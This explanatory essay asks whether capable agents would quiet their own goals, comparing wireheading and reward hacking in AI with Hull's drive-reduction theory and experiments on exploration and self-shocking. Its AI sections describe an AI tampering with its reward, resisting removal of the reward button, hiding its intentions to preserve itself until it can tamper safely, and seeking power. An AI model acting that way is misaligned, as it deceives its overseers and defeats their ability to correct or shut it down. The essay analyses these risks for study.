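# Would capable agents quiet their own goals? The evidence from drive-reduction psychology and from reward-trained AI

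## What it would mean for an agent to quiet its goals

In psychology and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses its actions in pursuit of goals, including animals, people and some computer programs. Many agents have an internal signal of how their goals are going. Hunger is one such signal in animals. The closest counterpart in machines that learn from experience is reward, a number that a training process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. The signal usually changes with progress towards the goal, because the ordinary way to end hunger is to eat. But the signal can also change without that progress, which gives an agent a way to end the pressure of a goal without achieving it. Some people expect capable agents, including advanced AI systems, to do this.

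A rat that has gone a day without food could eat, press a lever for a drug that numbs its hunger while its stomach stays empty, or, if an experimenter supplied the means, lose its appetite permanently. These would look alike to an observer at a distance, because in each case the rat stops searching for food.

Eating counts as fulfilment because it changes what hunger is about, the state of the rat's body. The drug gives signal relief, because it changes only the hunger signal. The body is as short of food as before, and hunger returns when the drug wears off. Losing the appetite is goal removal, because no signal is left to return and the rat would walk past a full dish. Signal relief and goal removal are the two ways of quieting a goal, which means ending its pull on behaviour without achieving what it is about. A full meal also ends the pull of hunger for some hours, but that is satiation,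 the ordinary result of getting what one wanted.

Whether quieting its goals looks attractive to an agent depends on which goals it uses to judge the change. The essayist Tomasik (2014) emphasizes timing. An agent that scores an action by the goals it will hold afterwards can get a perfect score by rewriting those goals. If it uses its current goals instead, it will see the rewrite as a disaster, just as a far-sighted rat would expect to starve if it lost its appetite.

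Machines allow cleaner versions of the same cases. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) observes that relieving a drive such as hunger usually serves the organism, but an intervention that relieves the drive directly can bypass that purpose. The study gives a simulated agent several needs that build up over time, rewards it for relieving them, and adds one action that sets every need to zero. This action changes the need levels used to calculate the agent's reward but not the reward formula, so it is purely signal relief. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading?* gives a simpler example, in which a counter in the agent's head tracks how satisfied it is and something reaches in and turns the counter up.

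AI researchers usually call this wireheading, a term that comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define it as manipulating the apparatus that measures reward instead of pursuing what the reward is meant to encourage. They class it as one kind of reward hacking, the broader practice of exploiting flaws in a reward. Most other reward hacking does not quiet a goal. For example, Metoyer's agent can also repeatedly drop a key and pick it up again, because each pick-up is rewarded. The reward signal accurately registers real pick-ups, and the agent stays active.

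### The hypothesis, and why it matters for AI

The hypothesis under test is that goal-directed learners tend to reduce the pressure of their goals by whatever route costs least, so that capable ones, with cheap routes open to them, would fall idle. It has a literary ancestor. Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress* includes a "law of least resistance", under which a dull machine does as it is told and a clever one first works out whether dodging the task would be easier. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post, sets the passage beside a joke by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward function. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

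1. An unmet goal exerts pressure, and lowering that pressure is what moves the agent.
2. Among the ways of lowering it, the agent finds and prefers the cheapest.
3. For a capable agent, quieting the goal is cheaper than fulfilling it.
4. Once the pressure has gone, nothing else moves the agent.

Each step can fail while the others hold. A capable agent might know of an easy trick but not regard it as a solution, or it might have no access to its own signal. The claim that a relieved agent has nothing else to do looks doubtful even before any experiment, since people who have just eaten generally turn to something else. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes using this pattern. If an AI has unintended wants that take few resources to meet, such as a wish for a high score, developers could satisfy them so that they influence its behavior less.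 According to the essay, other motives would then fill the gap, which can go badly. If 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious and hostile to its developers' aims, satisfying the easy part leaves the ambitious part driving almost everything the AI does.

Whether the hypothesis is true matters because an idle machine would be disappointing, but one that stays active may be dangerous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise this contrast in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer cannot specify human preferences exactly, so the agent maximises an approximation. Their baseline is the best expected result of any policy that carries no information about the environment or the designer's preferences (zero mutual information). The standard example is an untrained neural network, which would make a humanoid robot fall over and lie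 there. They call this level of performance "useless but benign". A highly competent agent that maximises a reward function unrelated to what people want can do far worse, because it has the skill to rearrange the world to suit that function.

Their everyday example is a coding agent at an electricity company. If it does nothing, staff keep running the grid as before. If it acts at random, it may cause minor problems, but it would need real competence even to get a code change accepted. If capable agents reliably quieted their goals, they would drift back towards this harmless baseline. But the baseline is the world before anyone deployed the AI, and if the staff have since left and the agent runs the grid, it is no longer harmless for the agent to fall idle.

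### Reward, policy and discounting

The predictions about AI depend on how reinforcement learning works. The agent observes its situation and picks an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward. A designer who wants a robot to collect empty cans might give it +1 for each can and a penalty when its battery runs flat. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy, and is now usually a large neural network. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely in similar situations.

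What training tries to raise is the total over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. If *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after it, and so on, the total, or return, is

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where the discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0 only the next reward counts. The closer γ comes to 1, the more far-sighted the objective.

Two agents with the same abilities and rewards can have different best choices if they discount future rewards differently. Suppose an agent can get a reward of either 0.5 now for resetting its own need signal or 1 for finishing a task 50 steps later. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the task is worth about 0.61 now, so it is the better choice. With γ at 0.95, the task is worth about 0.08, so resetting the signal is better.

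The formula includes no point at which the agent has had enough. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99, and any interruption lowers the total. Animals already have some satiation, but designers have to build it into an artificial agent, for instance by rewarding only the relief of a need. Tomasik points out that a reinforcement learner without boredom or diminishing returns may keep exploiting a single source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or thirst.

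This account of how training changes a policy leaves open what the trained agent is trying to do. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a circuit in a robot's network that makes the robot reach for nearby rubbish. If reaching for rubbish earns reward, training strengthens the circuit, even if the robot never thinks about reward. Similarly, natural selection shaped human beings by how many descendants they left, yet most people care about food, friends and children without caring how many copies of their genes exist.

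An agent shaped by reward may or may not aim at reward. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes illustrates the difference with hunger. Eating when hungry leads to reward in the brain, but wanting to eat is different from wanting reward. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he argues that agents that plan ahead are also generally trying to do something other than maximise their reward signal.

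"Generally" allows for exceptions, and ordinary training does little to reveal them. As long as doing the task is the only way to earn reward, a robot that cares about rubbish and a robot that cares about reward behave identically. Their behavior differs when they can earn reward without doing the task, or do the task without earning reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes one such test, in which developers credibly promise an AI high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A reward-seeker, an AI that tries to score well regardless of what its users or developers want, accepts the offer.

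### Three rival predictions

Suppose a capable agent comes across a cheap way to relieve its signal. It may go quiet, as the hypothesis has it. It may go on pursuing outcomes in the world, because an altered signal does not get it what it wants. Or it may pursue the reward signal without end. The differences show in what it does next:

| Prediction | Offered a button that relieves the signal | After pressing, or declining to | If someone tries to remove the button |
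|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes quiet | Presses it | Does little until the pressure returns | Does not resist while relieved |
| It pursues outcomes in the world | Ignores it, unless pressing helps with the task | Carries on with the task | Has no reason to object |
| It pursues the reward signal without end | Presses it | Keeps pressing, and secures the supply | Resists, if it can |

The same discovery thus leads to idleness in one case and to a struggle over the button in another. According to AISafety.info, wireheading could be benign if the AI simply stopped doing anything, but a serious problem if a powerful AI took steps to keep people from ending the wireheading. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), an early and influential survey of AI accidents, leaned towards the second outcome, saying that an agent that finds an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined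 to stop".

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) extends this argument to an AI that could overwrite its own reward. If the AI did so immediately, its operators might notice and shut it down. It would do better to hide its intentions until it had enough power to tamper safely, and then hold its reward at the maximum indefinitely. The prospect of future tampering would therefore be enough to motivate self-preservation and deception. The paper calls this scenario speculative, and the scenario assumes that the agent aims at reward, which is the point in dispute.

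Pursuing outcomes is not safe by default either, because safety depends on which outcomes the AI pursues. An AI with an arbitrary long-term goal would have reason to seek power, since power helps with almost any such goal. Byrnes considers an AI whose only desire is for a person to press a certain button, an event in the world that happens to trigger its reward. He suggests that with enough power it might force people to press the button over and over, or drug them into wanting to.

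Real agents may mix these patterns. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three sorts of motive that training could favour about equally: seeking reward (or something close to it), seeking a long-term goal for which good scores are a means, and a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn high reward. An agent that simply idles is not on that list. Idling during training forfeits reward, so training would weaken whatever produced it. The exception is an agent that can get its reward by tampering, because training would then strengthen the tampering. An agent can also do nothing useful because it never learned the task, which is different from being content.

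### Why a theory of animal motivation counts as evidence

The hypothesis is about goal-directed learners in general, and animals are the ones scientists have studied longest. Psychology had a similar general theory, Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which held that rewards are rewarding because they reduce an internal state of need. If animals regularly work for things that relieve no need, then lowering pressure cannot be what motivates every learner. The animal evidence is also relevant to machines because researchers modelled many of the core algorithms of reinforcement learning on animal learning.

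An animal that doesn't quiet its goals may lack the means to do so. Tomasik notes that nobody can come to believe something by willpower alone, because the brain has no wiring from deliberate control to the connections that store beliefs. A creature fleeing a predator, for example, cannot decide to feel that it is lying on a beach. Experiments that give animals direct access to their own signals, through an electrode or a drug, therefore provide better evidence of whether animals would quiet their goals than observations of animals that never had the chance.

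Animals also have an evolutionary history that machines lack. Natural selection works against animals that are content to fake their own signals, because an animal that only numbs its hunger leaves fewer offspring. Reinforcement learning selects for the reward itself, so if tampering raises the recorded reward and that record feeds the training, the training reinforces the tampering it ought to weed out. The hypothesis could therefore hold for some machines even if Hull was wrong about rats.

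## Hull's drive-reduction theory

Clark Hull (1884–1952) was an American psychologist at Yale who wanted to make the study of behaviour a natural science, with a short list of postulates from which anyone could deduce what an animal would do. He published the best-known version of his theory in *Principles of Behavior* (1943) and kept revising it until he died. The theory gave experimenters a way to test on rats the first step of the go-quiet hypothesis, that agents act because of pressure from unmet goals.

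### Need, drive and habit

In Hull's theory, a need is a physical shortage or harm, such as too little food in the tissues or a painful shock. Needs produce drive, an internal state that energises behaviour. A rat that has not eaten becomes hungry, and hunger keeps it moving and trying things until it finds food. *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, a university textbook chapter, explains why Hull tied learning to drive rather than directly to need. Eating relieves hunger almost at once, but the nutrients take much longer to reach the cells. A reward has to follow an action closely to teach anything, so the learning must come from the quick fall in drive.

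Hull called this reinforcement. If an animal responds to a stimulus and its drive then falls, the connection between that stimulus and that response becomes stronger. For example, a rat that turns left at a junction and then eats becomes more likely to turn left there. The strength of the connection is habit strength, *H*, which grows with the number of rewarded trials, *N*:

*H* = 1 − 10^(−*aN*)

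Here *a* is the individual animal's learning rate, which Hull measured as 0.0305 in one experiment. At that rate, habit strength reaches about 0.50 after ten rewarded trials, 0.75 after twenty and 0.88 after thirty. Every ten trials close about half the remaining gap to the maximum of 1.

In Hull's system, habits never weaken. When a response is no longer rewarded, a rat eventually stops making it, which psychologists call extinction. Hull explained this as inhibition building up against a habit that was still intact. Part of this inhibition was a kind of drive. Every response leaves some fatigue, and resting reduces it, so rest is reinforcing. An animal can therefore learn to do nothing in a place where it has worked without reward.

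Hunger, thirst and pain are primary drives, which are unlearned. But people also work for money and approval, which satisfy no bodily need directly. *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, Hull's restatement of the theory dated November 1949, derives such motives from the primary drives in two ways. First, a neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies reinforcement becomes a reinforcer itself. Second, if a neutral stimulus regularly accompanies a drive and the drive then drops sharply, the stimulus becomes able to arouse a secondary drive.

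Both processes apply to money. Coins regularly come before food and warmth, so getting coins becomes rewarding. An empty purse goes with hunger and cold, so seeing one becomes unpleasant in itself, and earning money relieves the feeling. Approval could become rewarding in the same way, because a parent's smiles accompany feeding and comfort. This let Hull trace any human ambition back to a few bodily needs. It also made the theory hard to refute, since a defender could answer almost any counterexample by supposing that the animal had once learned to connect the activity with food.

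### Why drive multiplies habit

The central equation gives the strength of an animal's tendency to make a particular response at a particular moment. Hull called this the reaction potential, *E*:

*E* = *D* × *H*

*D* is the animal's total drive. According to Brown's *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), habits determine what the animal does, and drive determines how strongly it does it. Hunger, thirst and pain all add to the same *D*, so drive alone cannot make a rat turn left instead of right.

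Brown applies the equation to an experiment by Koch and Daniel (1945), who trained rats to press a bar for food after 22 hours without eating. The experimenters then let the rats eat their fill and tested them again. The median of the 32 rats pressed the bar once before going five minutes without a press. Suppose the habit has a strength of 5 and 22 hours of hunger produce a drive of 10. The reaction potential is 5 × 10 = 50, and the rat presses. If a large meal cuts drive to 1, the reaction potential falls to 5 × 1 = 5. Hull assumed that a response occurs only when its reaction potential exceeds a threshold, so if the threshold is above 5, the rat does not press. It still knows how to press the bar and will start again when it is hungry.

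If drive and habit were added instead, a well-trained rat would still have some tendency to press even with no drive. Multiplication also leads to a separate prediction about choices. Suppose a rat has a habit of strength 10 for the left bar and 5 for the right bar. At a drive of 4, the reaction potentials are 40 and 20, a gap of 20. At a drive of 2, they are 20 and 10, a gap of 10. Because reaction potentials fluctuate from moment to moment, the rat should follow the weaker habit more often when the gap is small. Hungrier rats should therefore choose the better-rewarded bar more consistently. Under addition, the gap would be 5 at every level of hunger. Ramond (1954) rewarded rats twice as often for one bar as for the other, and Brown found the results consistent with multiplication.

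### The evidence from hungry rats

In the 1943 book Hull did not say exactly how drive depends on hours without food. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* criticises him for leaving the relationship "stated somewhat casually", presumably for later experiments to fill in. By 1949 Hull had a detailed curve, based largely on a doctoral dissertation by H. G. Yamaguchi. Drive rises steadily for the first three hours, levels off, then climbs to a peak at about 59 hours. After that it declines as starvation weakens the animal, and at around 100 hours it is too low to produce a response. The rat's need for food is greater than ever by then, so even within Hull's theory drive is an imperfect signal of need.

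Researchers usually measured the combined effect of habit and drive by training rats to press a lever for food, stopping the food, and counting how many times the rats pressed before giving up. Perin (1942) and several later experimenters found that rats pressed more times the longer they had gone without food. Yamaguchi (1951) ran one of the larger studies, with 36 to 66 rats at each of five levels of hunger. The rats gave up after an average of 14.9 presses at 3 hours without food, 15.8 at 12 hours, 24.4 at 24 hours, 32.2 at 48 hours and 40.0 at 72 hours.

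These results agree with the equation, but Brown points out that they do not isolate drive. In experiments like Perin's, all the rats learned at one level of hunger and some then underwent extinction at another. Hunger has its own sensations, such as stomach contractions, and a rat that learned to press while feeling them may press less when they are absent. Yamaguchi avoided this problem by testing each group at the hunger level it was trained at, but the hungrier rats may have formed stronger habits during training.

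An experiment by Cotton (1953) raises a more serious doubt. Cotton trained rats to run down an alley for food after 0, 6, 16 and 22 hours without eating, until they were used to running at every level of hunger. Across all trials, hungrier rats took less time. But when Cotton excluded the trials on which a rat stopped to do something else, such as sniffing, hunger made little difference to speed. Much of the effect seems to have come from hungry rats being less easily distracted, rather than from drive adding force to each movement. The less hungry rats also turned to other activities, which is hard to explain with a theory in which lower drive should weaken every response.

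### Why the theory dominated

Despite these difficulties, Hull's was the leading theory of learning in the 1940s and much of the 1950s, because it explained a wide range of findings with a few terms. *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* credits it with explaining why learning is fast at first and then slows down, why rewards work better when they come quickly, and why spaced practice is more effective than the same amount packed together (fatigue has time to wear off). The theory could also explain how rats take a simple detour. In a maze with three routes to food, rats settle on the shortest, and if an experimenter blocks it before the other routes rejoin it, they generally switch to the second shortest. On Hull's account, each route has its own habit strength, and the rat takes the available route with the strongest habit.

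The same scheme applied to pain. In Amsel (1950), rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty learned to run out of an electrified alley, and ran faster from strong shocks than from weak ones. Broadhurst (1957) found that rats swam faster through an underwater alley the longer he had kept them from breathing, up to about 20 seconds. The theory was attractively simple because it treated hunger, shock and suffocation as sources of one quantity.

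Hull's theory was also unusually explicit. He stated his postulates as equations so that experiments could show where they were wrong, and he expected to keep changing them. His 1949 list has eighteen postulates, up from sixteen in the earlier one, and he had dropped part of one because the evidence contradicted it. Brown knew many of the objections when he wrote in 1961, but he still judged the theory probably the most useful account of motivation available and knew of no other that had led to so much experimental work.

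### The repairs

Some of that work forced larger changes to the theory. In the 1943 version, a bigger reward produced a bigger fall in drive and so a stronger habit. Leo Crespi changed the size of the reward after training. Rats that had been running for 64 pellets slowed down as soon as the reward fell to 16, and rats that went from 4 pellets to 16 sped up sharply. Hull's equation could not explain the slowdown. Habits never weaken in his theory, so a smaller reward could only make them grow more slowly, and the rats were no less hungry than before.

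Hull's solution was a new term, *K*, for incentive motivation, the pull of the reward itself. In the 1949 postulates it depends on the weight of the food. Leaving out the terms for stimulus intensity and for delay of reward, the equation became:

*E* = *D* × *K* × *H*

When the reward shrinks, *K* falls at once and the rat slows down. Hull also gave up the idea that the size of a reward affects how much an animal learns. Any effective reward now added the same amount to habit strength, and its size affected only performance. This was a substantial concession, because two equally hungry and equally trained rats could now behave differently depending on the reward at the end of the alley.

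The new term did not explain everything Crespi had found. Di Lollo and Lumsden (1962), in *The Crespi Effect*, describe an overshoot in both directions. Rats moved to a larger reward run faster than the new reward alone would predict (the elation effect), and rats moved to a smaller one run slower than rats that have only ever had the smaller one (the depression effect). Later experimenters had trouble reproducing the elation effect, but *The effect of chlorpromazine on the depression effect* calls the depression effect one of the most reliable phenomena in rat psychology. If *K* depended only on the current weight of food, rats moved to a smaller reward would run at the same speed as rats that had always had it, so the difference has to come from what the rats had learned to expect.

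Kenneth Spence, Hull's former student and closest ally, explained incentive through learning. He proposed that as a rat learns that an alley leads to food, the sight of the alley begins to trigger small parts of the eating response, which energise its running. According to *Magnitude of reward in selective learning*, Spence assumed in 1956 that *K* depends on how vigorously the animal eats the reward. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, notes that researchers struggled to confirm that such bodily responses motivate behaviour. Later experiments supported the more general idea that cues for a reward can motivate behaviour through learned expectations.

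In Hull's revised equation, drive still multiplies everything, so an animal with no drive does nothing, however large the reward. Spence instead added drive and incentive before multiplying by habit, giving *E* = (*D* + *K*) × *H*. An animal with no drive could then still act because it had learned to expect something good. Spence's equation therefore gives up the claim that only a need can make an animal act.

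Hull also revised his definition of reinforcement. In 1943 he had described it sometimes as the reduction of a need and sometimes as the reduction of the drive that comes with it. By 1949 his postulate defined it as a drop in the sensory signals characteristic of a need, such as stomach pangs or a dry throat. He changed it partly because rats would work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no food value. Saccharin could not reinforce behavior by reducing the body's need for food, but it might do so by softening the sensations of hunger.

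This change brought the theory much closer to the hypothesis about quieting goals. A drug that numbed a rat's hunger would have taught it nothing when reinforcement meant reducing a need. Under the new definition, reducing the signals of a need was enough, so the drug could reward the rat as well as a meal, and the rat should learn to take it. Hull had conceded that animals learn to do what reduces these signals, even when the signals no longer track their welfare.

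### Two predictions about a quiet agent

Hull's equation implies that an animal with every drive at zero should do nothing. If *D* is 0, then *E* is 0 for every response, no matter how well the animal has learned it or how much food is on offer. The animal should also learn nothing, because without a drive to reduce, nothing can act as reinforcement. These implications match the prediction that a relieved AI agent would go quiet. Whether a meal, a drug or a permanent loss of appetite removed the drive should affect only how long the animal stays idle.

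This is hard to test because a living animal rarely has every drive at zero. Koch and Daniel's well-fed rats had been kept away from mates, and sexual deprivation was supposed to add to the same general *D*. On a strict reading, some drive should have remained to keep them pressing the bar. Brown suggests that eating so much gave them a competing urge to rest. That may be right, but it shows how flexible the theory was, since it could attribute a fed rat's stillness to low drive and its activity to some other drive. A fair test needs an animal whose known needs have all been met and an activity that serves none of them. Later studies of exploration tried to provide both.

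*Extinction of an instrumental running response in rats in the absence of frustration and nonreinforcement* reports a simpler experiment on what happens to an established habit when hunger is removed. Four groups of ten rats, half of them hungry, ran down an alley for food, and only the hungry rats got faster with training. All the rats then ran with full stomachs for ten pellets. Those that had trained hungry were faster at first, but slowed towards the others' speed over further trials. If hunger were all that drove them, their advantage should have disappeared as soon as they were full. The gradual decline fits Spence's version better, with a learned expectation that kept them running for a while and then faded.

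The second prediction is that anything that raises drive should act as a punishment. This follows indirectly, since Hull's postulates contain no separate law of punishment. When an action raises drive, whatever the animal does to lower it again, such as backing away or stopping, is reinforced. That competing habit grows with each repetition until it is stronger than the original one, which is not erased because habits cannot weaken in Hull's theory. Rats quickly learn to get away from shock, which fits the prediction well.

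The prediction also implies that an animal should never learn to do something whose only effect is to increase its own drive, and that it should not keep returning to a source of excitement that leaves its needs unmet. A defender of the theory could explain a well-fed rat's activity as the result of a leftover drive, but would find it much harder to explain a rat that worked to make its own drive stronger.

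## Behavioural experiments on exploration and rewards that relieve no need

Sheffield, Wulff and Backer (1951) found that male rats learned to run through a maze to a female in heat, even though reaching her aroused their sexual drive without relieving it. The males had never mated before. Each could mount the female, but the experimenters removed him before he ejaculated. By Hull's theory, the males should have learned nothing from this, and might have learned to stay away. According to *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, those that were keen on the female learned much better than those that showed little interest.

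Sheffield thought the act of mounting was itself the reward. On this view, animals find eating, drinking and copulating rewarding whether or not relief follows, and they learn more the more vigorously they do these things. The difference between keen and indifferent males fits this view, but it is only a correlation, and later researchers did not always find that vigour and learning went together. A defender of Hull could answer that mounting briefly eased some of the sensations of sexual arousal. Nobody could measure those sensations, so this is hard to rule out, but the males were presumably more aroused after meeting the female than before.

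Saccharin raised a similar problem for hunger. Sheffield and Roby (1950) used it to teach rats a response. The rats had never tasted saccharin, so they could not have learned to associate it with being fed. Even if its sweetness reminded them of something nourishing, the effect should have worn off as they learned that saccharin did not nourish them. Hull's revised definition of reinforcement could account for the result if saccharin dulled hunger pangs by filling the stomach. But rats work harder for some concentrations of saccharin than for others. They also drink more of the concentrations they work harder for, so their stomachs may well be fuller, but taste would still have to explain why they drink more. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, listed saccharin and interrupted copulation among the results that would be a problem for drive theory even if psychologists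 added a drive to explore.

Some of the best evidence for Hull's view came from an experiment that fed some rats without letting them taste the food. Miller and Kessen (1952) trained rats in a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a choice between left and right. One group drank milk as its reward, a second received milk through a tube into the stomach, and a third received salt water the same way. The second group learned the maze without tasting the milk, so relief from hunger can be rewarding by itself. The rats that drank their milk learned faster, and the salt-water group did worst. The salt-water result counts against Hull's explanation of saccharin, because salt water also fills the stomach.

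The advantage of drinking could mean that taste is itself a reward, or that drinking brings more relief. Berkun, Kessen and Miller (1952) found that milk taken by mouth reduced hunger more than milk delivered by tube. Miller and Kessen's experiment therefore supports a modest version of Hull's theory, in which relief is one kind of reward. The saccharin and copulation experiments make it hard to believe that relief is the only kind.

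### Animals that work to look, handle and explore

Solving a puzzle, unlike eating or sex, meets no recognised need. Harlow, Harlow and Meyer (1950) gave eight rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle made of latches, with no reward for opening it. The monkeys worked at it repeatedly and became good at it. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* reports that when Harlow began rewarding monkeys for playing with puzzles, they spontaneously handled the puzzles less than monkeys that had never been rewarded. If they had been handling the puzzles in the hope of food, receiving it should have made them do so more.

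Robert Butler, who worked with Harlow, shut monkeys in a box with two doors, one marked yellow and the other blue. Only one colour opened, and the reward for choosing it was a view of the laboratory (Butler, 1953). The monkeys learned which colour to push. Butler reports in *Stimulation Drives*, an encyclopedia article reviewing this research, that monkeys will hold open a spring-loaded door for several hours a day, day after day, if there is something lively to watch. A view of other monkeys always interested them. Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a textbook figure based on Butler and Harlow (1954), notes that the sight of a toy train was a strong incentive and the sight of a bowl of fruit a weaker one. The monkeys could not eat the fruit, so this compares only two sights, but it suggests that they were not simply looking out for food.

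Sounds and objects to handle could also serve as rewards. In another experiment, a monkey alone in a soundproofed room had two levers, one of which played 12 seconds of sound from the colony. Each monkey preferred that lever, and when the experimenters moved the sound to the other lever, the monkeys switched too. In a third, monkeys faced pairs of screw eyes, one red and one green, and only the red ones came out of the board. Within a few sessions they reached for the red ones and mostly left the green ones alone, though their only reward was holding a screw for a few seconds.

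Rats will also work for a chance to explore. Montgomery (1954) gave them a choice between two arms, one of which led to a large maze with no food in it, and they learned to choose that arm. Butler's review reports that rats will turn a wheel to get into an empty compartment next door and cross an electrified grid to reach an area divided into many compartments. They will also learn to tell a bright panel from a dark one if each correct choice earns them 60 seconds in a maze. Hebb mentions unpublished work at McGill University by Mahut and Havelka, in which rats could reach food by a short, direct path or by a longer, changeable one that involved searching. They very often took the longer one, whereas an animal that wanted only to end its hunger with the least effort would take the short one.

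The usual defence is that the animals had once learned to connect exploring with food. This is plausible for an adult rat but less so for an infant monkey. Rhesus monkeys start handling objects within days of birth, and by two or three months they will solve simple problems for the chance to handle something. Hunger may still affect exploration. Butler counted about twenty studies of whether hungry or thirsty rats explore more. The results were markedly inconsistent, partly because many experimenters measured how far a rat walked rather than how much it investigated. He thought hunger probably does increase curiosity. Even if it does, well-fed animals also explore.

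Most of these experiments are about seventy years old, and the summaries rarely give the number of animals. A recent experiment with modern statistics had a similar but less dramatic result. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game with no reward. Pressing either of two buttons made a puppet pop up from behind a hedge. With one button the puppet appeared in nearly the same place every time, and with the other its position was moderately unpredictable. In baseline sessions, the buttons played the usual sounds but no puppet appeared.

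The macaques chose the moderately unpredictable button 57.1% of the time when the puppet appeared, against 47.5% in the baseline. In a second experiment, which compared moderate with high unpredictability, the figures were 59.9% and 46.4%. The macaques were also quicker to press the moderate button again. But only eight animals in the first experiment and five in the second played enough to count. In the first experiment, the preference within the puppet sessions alone was too weak to distinguish from an even split. So macaques will do something for no reward and have some preference about what happens, but these animals slowed down in later trials and sessions, which suggests that they were losing interest.

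### A maze learned before any food

Hull's theory also held that learning requires reinforcement. Tolman and Honzik (1930) tested this using a design that Blodgett had published a year earlier. Hungry rats went through a complicated maze once a day. One group always found food at the end and soon made few errors. Another never found any and improved only slightly. A third group found no food for ten days, then found it on the eleventh. The next day these rats made about as few errors as the group that had been fed all along. They had evidently been learning the layout for ten days but had no reason to use it until there was food to reach. Psychologists call this latent learning.

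Hull's revised theory could explain some of this. Because the size of a reward no longer affected learning, a defender could argue that being lifted out of the maze each day was enough of a reward to form the habits from the start. The food on day eleven would then have raised the incentive term, *K*. The argument is coherent, but it requires that the rats were getting a reward that nobody noticed and that hardly changed their behaviour for ten days.

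These rats were hungry, so the experiment provides little evidence about what satisfied animals do. It bears on the go-quiet hypothesis indirectly, because if animals can learn about their surroundings without relieving a need, then an animal whose needs are met can go on learning, contrary to Hull's prediction.

### People with nothing to do

Bexton, Heron and Scott (1954) studied McGill students whose bodily needs were met. They paid the students $20 a day plus room and board to do nothing. The students saw nothing and heard and touched very little, 24 hours a day. They were in no pain, and the experimenters fed them whenever they asked. Hebb points out that the pay was far more than they could earn elsewhere, so they should have been glad to stay.

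The students were content for perhaps four to eight hours, then became increasingly unhappy and came to want stimulation of almost any kind. In an early trial, some could ask for a recorded talk, written for six-year-olds, on the dangers of alcohol. A student might request it 15 to 20 times in 30 hours. Others repeatedly asked for an old stock-market report. One student who badly needed money gave up his $20 a day for a hard-labour job that paid $7 or $8.

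Hebb reports these as striking cases and doesn't say how common they were. Besides leaving the students idle, isolation affected their thinking. After four or five hours they said they could no longer follow a connected train of thought, and their performance on problem-solving and intelligence tests fell. Some of their craving may have been a wish to escape a state the experiment had created. The study shows that people with their bodily needs met can be desperate for something to happen, but it does not show how they would behave in comfortable, ordinary surroundings.

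Hebb had run a gentler experiment in a Montreal school around 1930. He told about 600 pupils, aged 6 to 15, that they no longer had to work. Pupils who disturbed others were sent out to play as a punishment, and those who behaved well got more work as a reward. Within a day or two, all of them found that, within limits, they preferred working to not working. Hebb describes no comparison class, and calling work a reward may have made it more appealing.

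Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) ran eleven studies, reported in *Just think*, and concluded that people generally do not enjoy having nothing to do but think. In the tenth study, 55 students first tried a mild electric shock, and 76% said they would pay to avoid another. Each student then sat alone for 15 minutes with a button that would repeat the shock and instructions to entertain themselves with their thoughts. Twenty-five students (45%) pressed the button, including 71% of the men and 26% of the women. Most of them pressed it once or twice, but one pressed it 119 times and another 190.

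Wilson and colleagues took this to mean that many people would rather have a shock than be left with their thoughts. That is close to a drive-reduction explanation, in which people choose the shock because it relieves something worse. Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, re-examined the data and disagreed. Of the 42 students who had said they would pay to avoid the shock, 24 never took one. On average, the 42 had rated the shock 4.12 on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral, so it was barely unpleasant. Among the 18 who did shock themselves, 14 gave some form of curiosity as a reason and four mentioned boredom. None of the 18 reported unpleasant thoughts, and 12 described pleasant ones, such as thoughts of friends and beach holidays.

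Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking, and were surprised that participants did not enjoy it very much even with time to choose their topics beforehand. They may be right about thinking, but that doesn't explain the shocks, and people's stated reasons for a choice are weak evidence either way.

Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) directly tested the relief explanation in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*. They adjusted the shock until each person found it slightly painful, and offered a choice of buttons. If people only want a distraction from thinking, they should choose the button that hurts least.

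| Experiment | What participants could press | How many shocked themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild, familiar, strong or random shocks | 62 of 70 (89%) |
| 2 | The same, after trying each one first | 47 of 59 (80%) |
| 3 | Mild, familiar or strong shocks, or a button that did nothing | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| 4 | One familiar shock, with help in thinking pleasant or unpleasant thoughts, or no help | 54 of 91 (59%) |

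The self-shocking result replicated, with higher rates than in the original study. Most people tried every available strength of shock, and most still took shocks when they could press a harmless button instead. In the fourth experiment, people given a list of worries to think about were not significantly more likely to shock themselves than people given a list of pleasant topics. Button presses were most frequent in the first few minutes and then declined, whereas boredom should increase with time.

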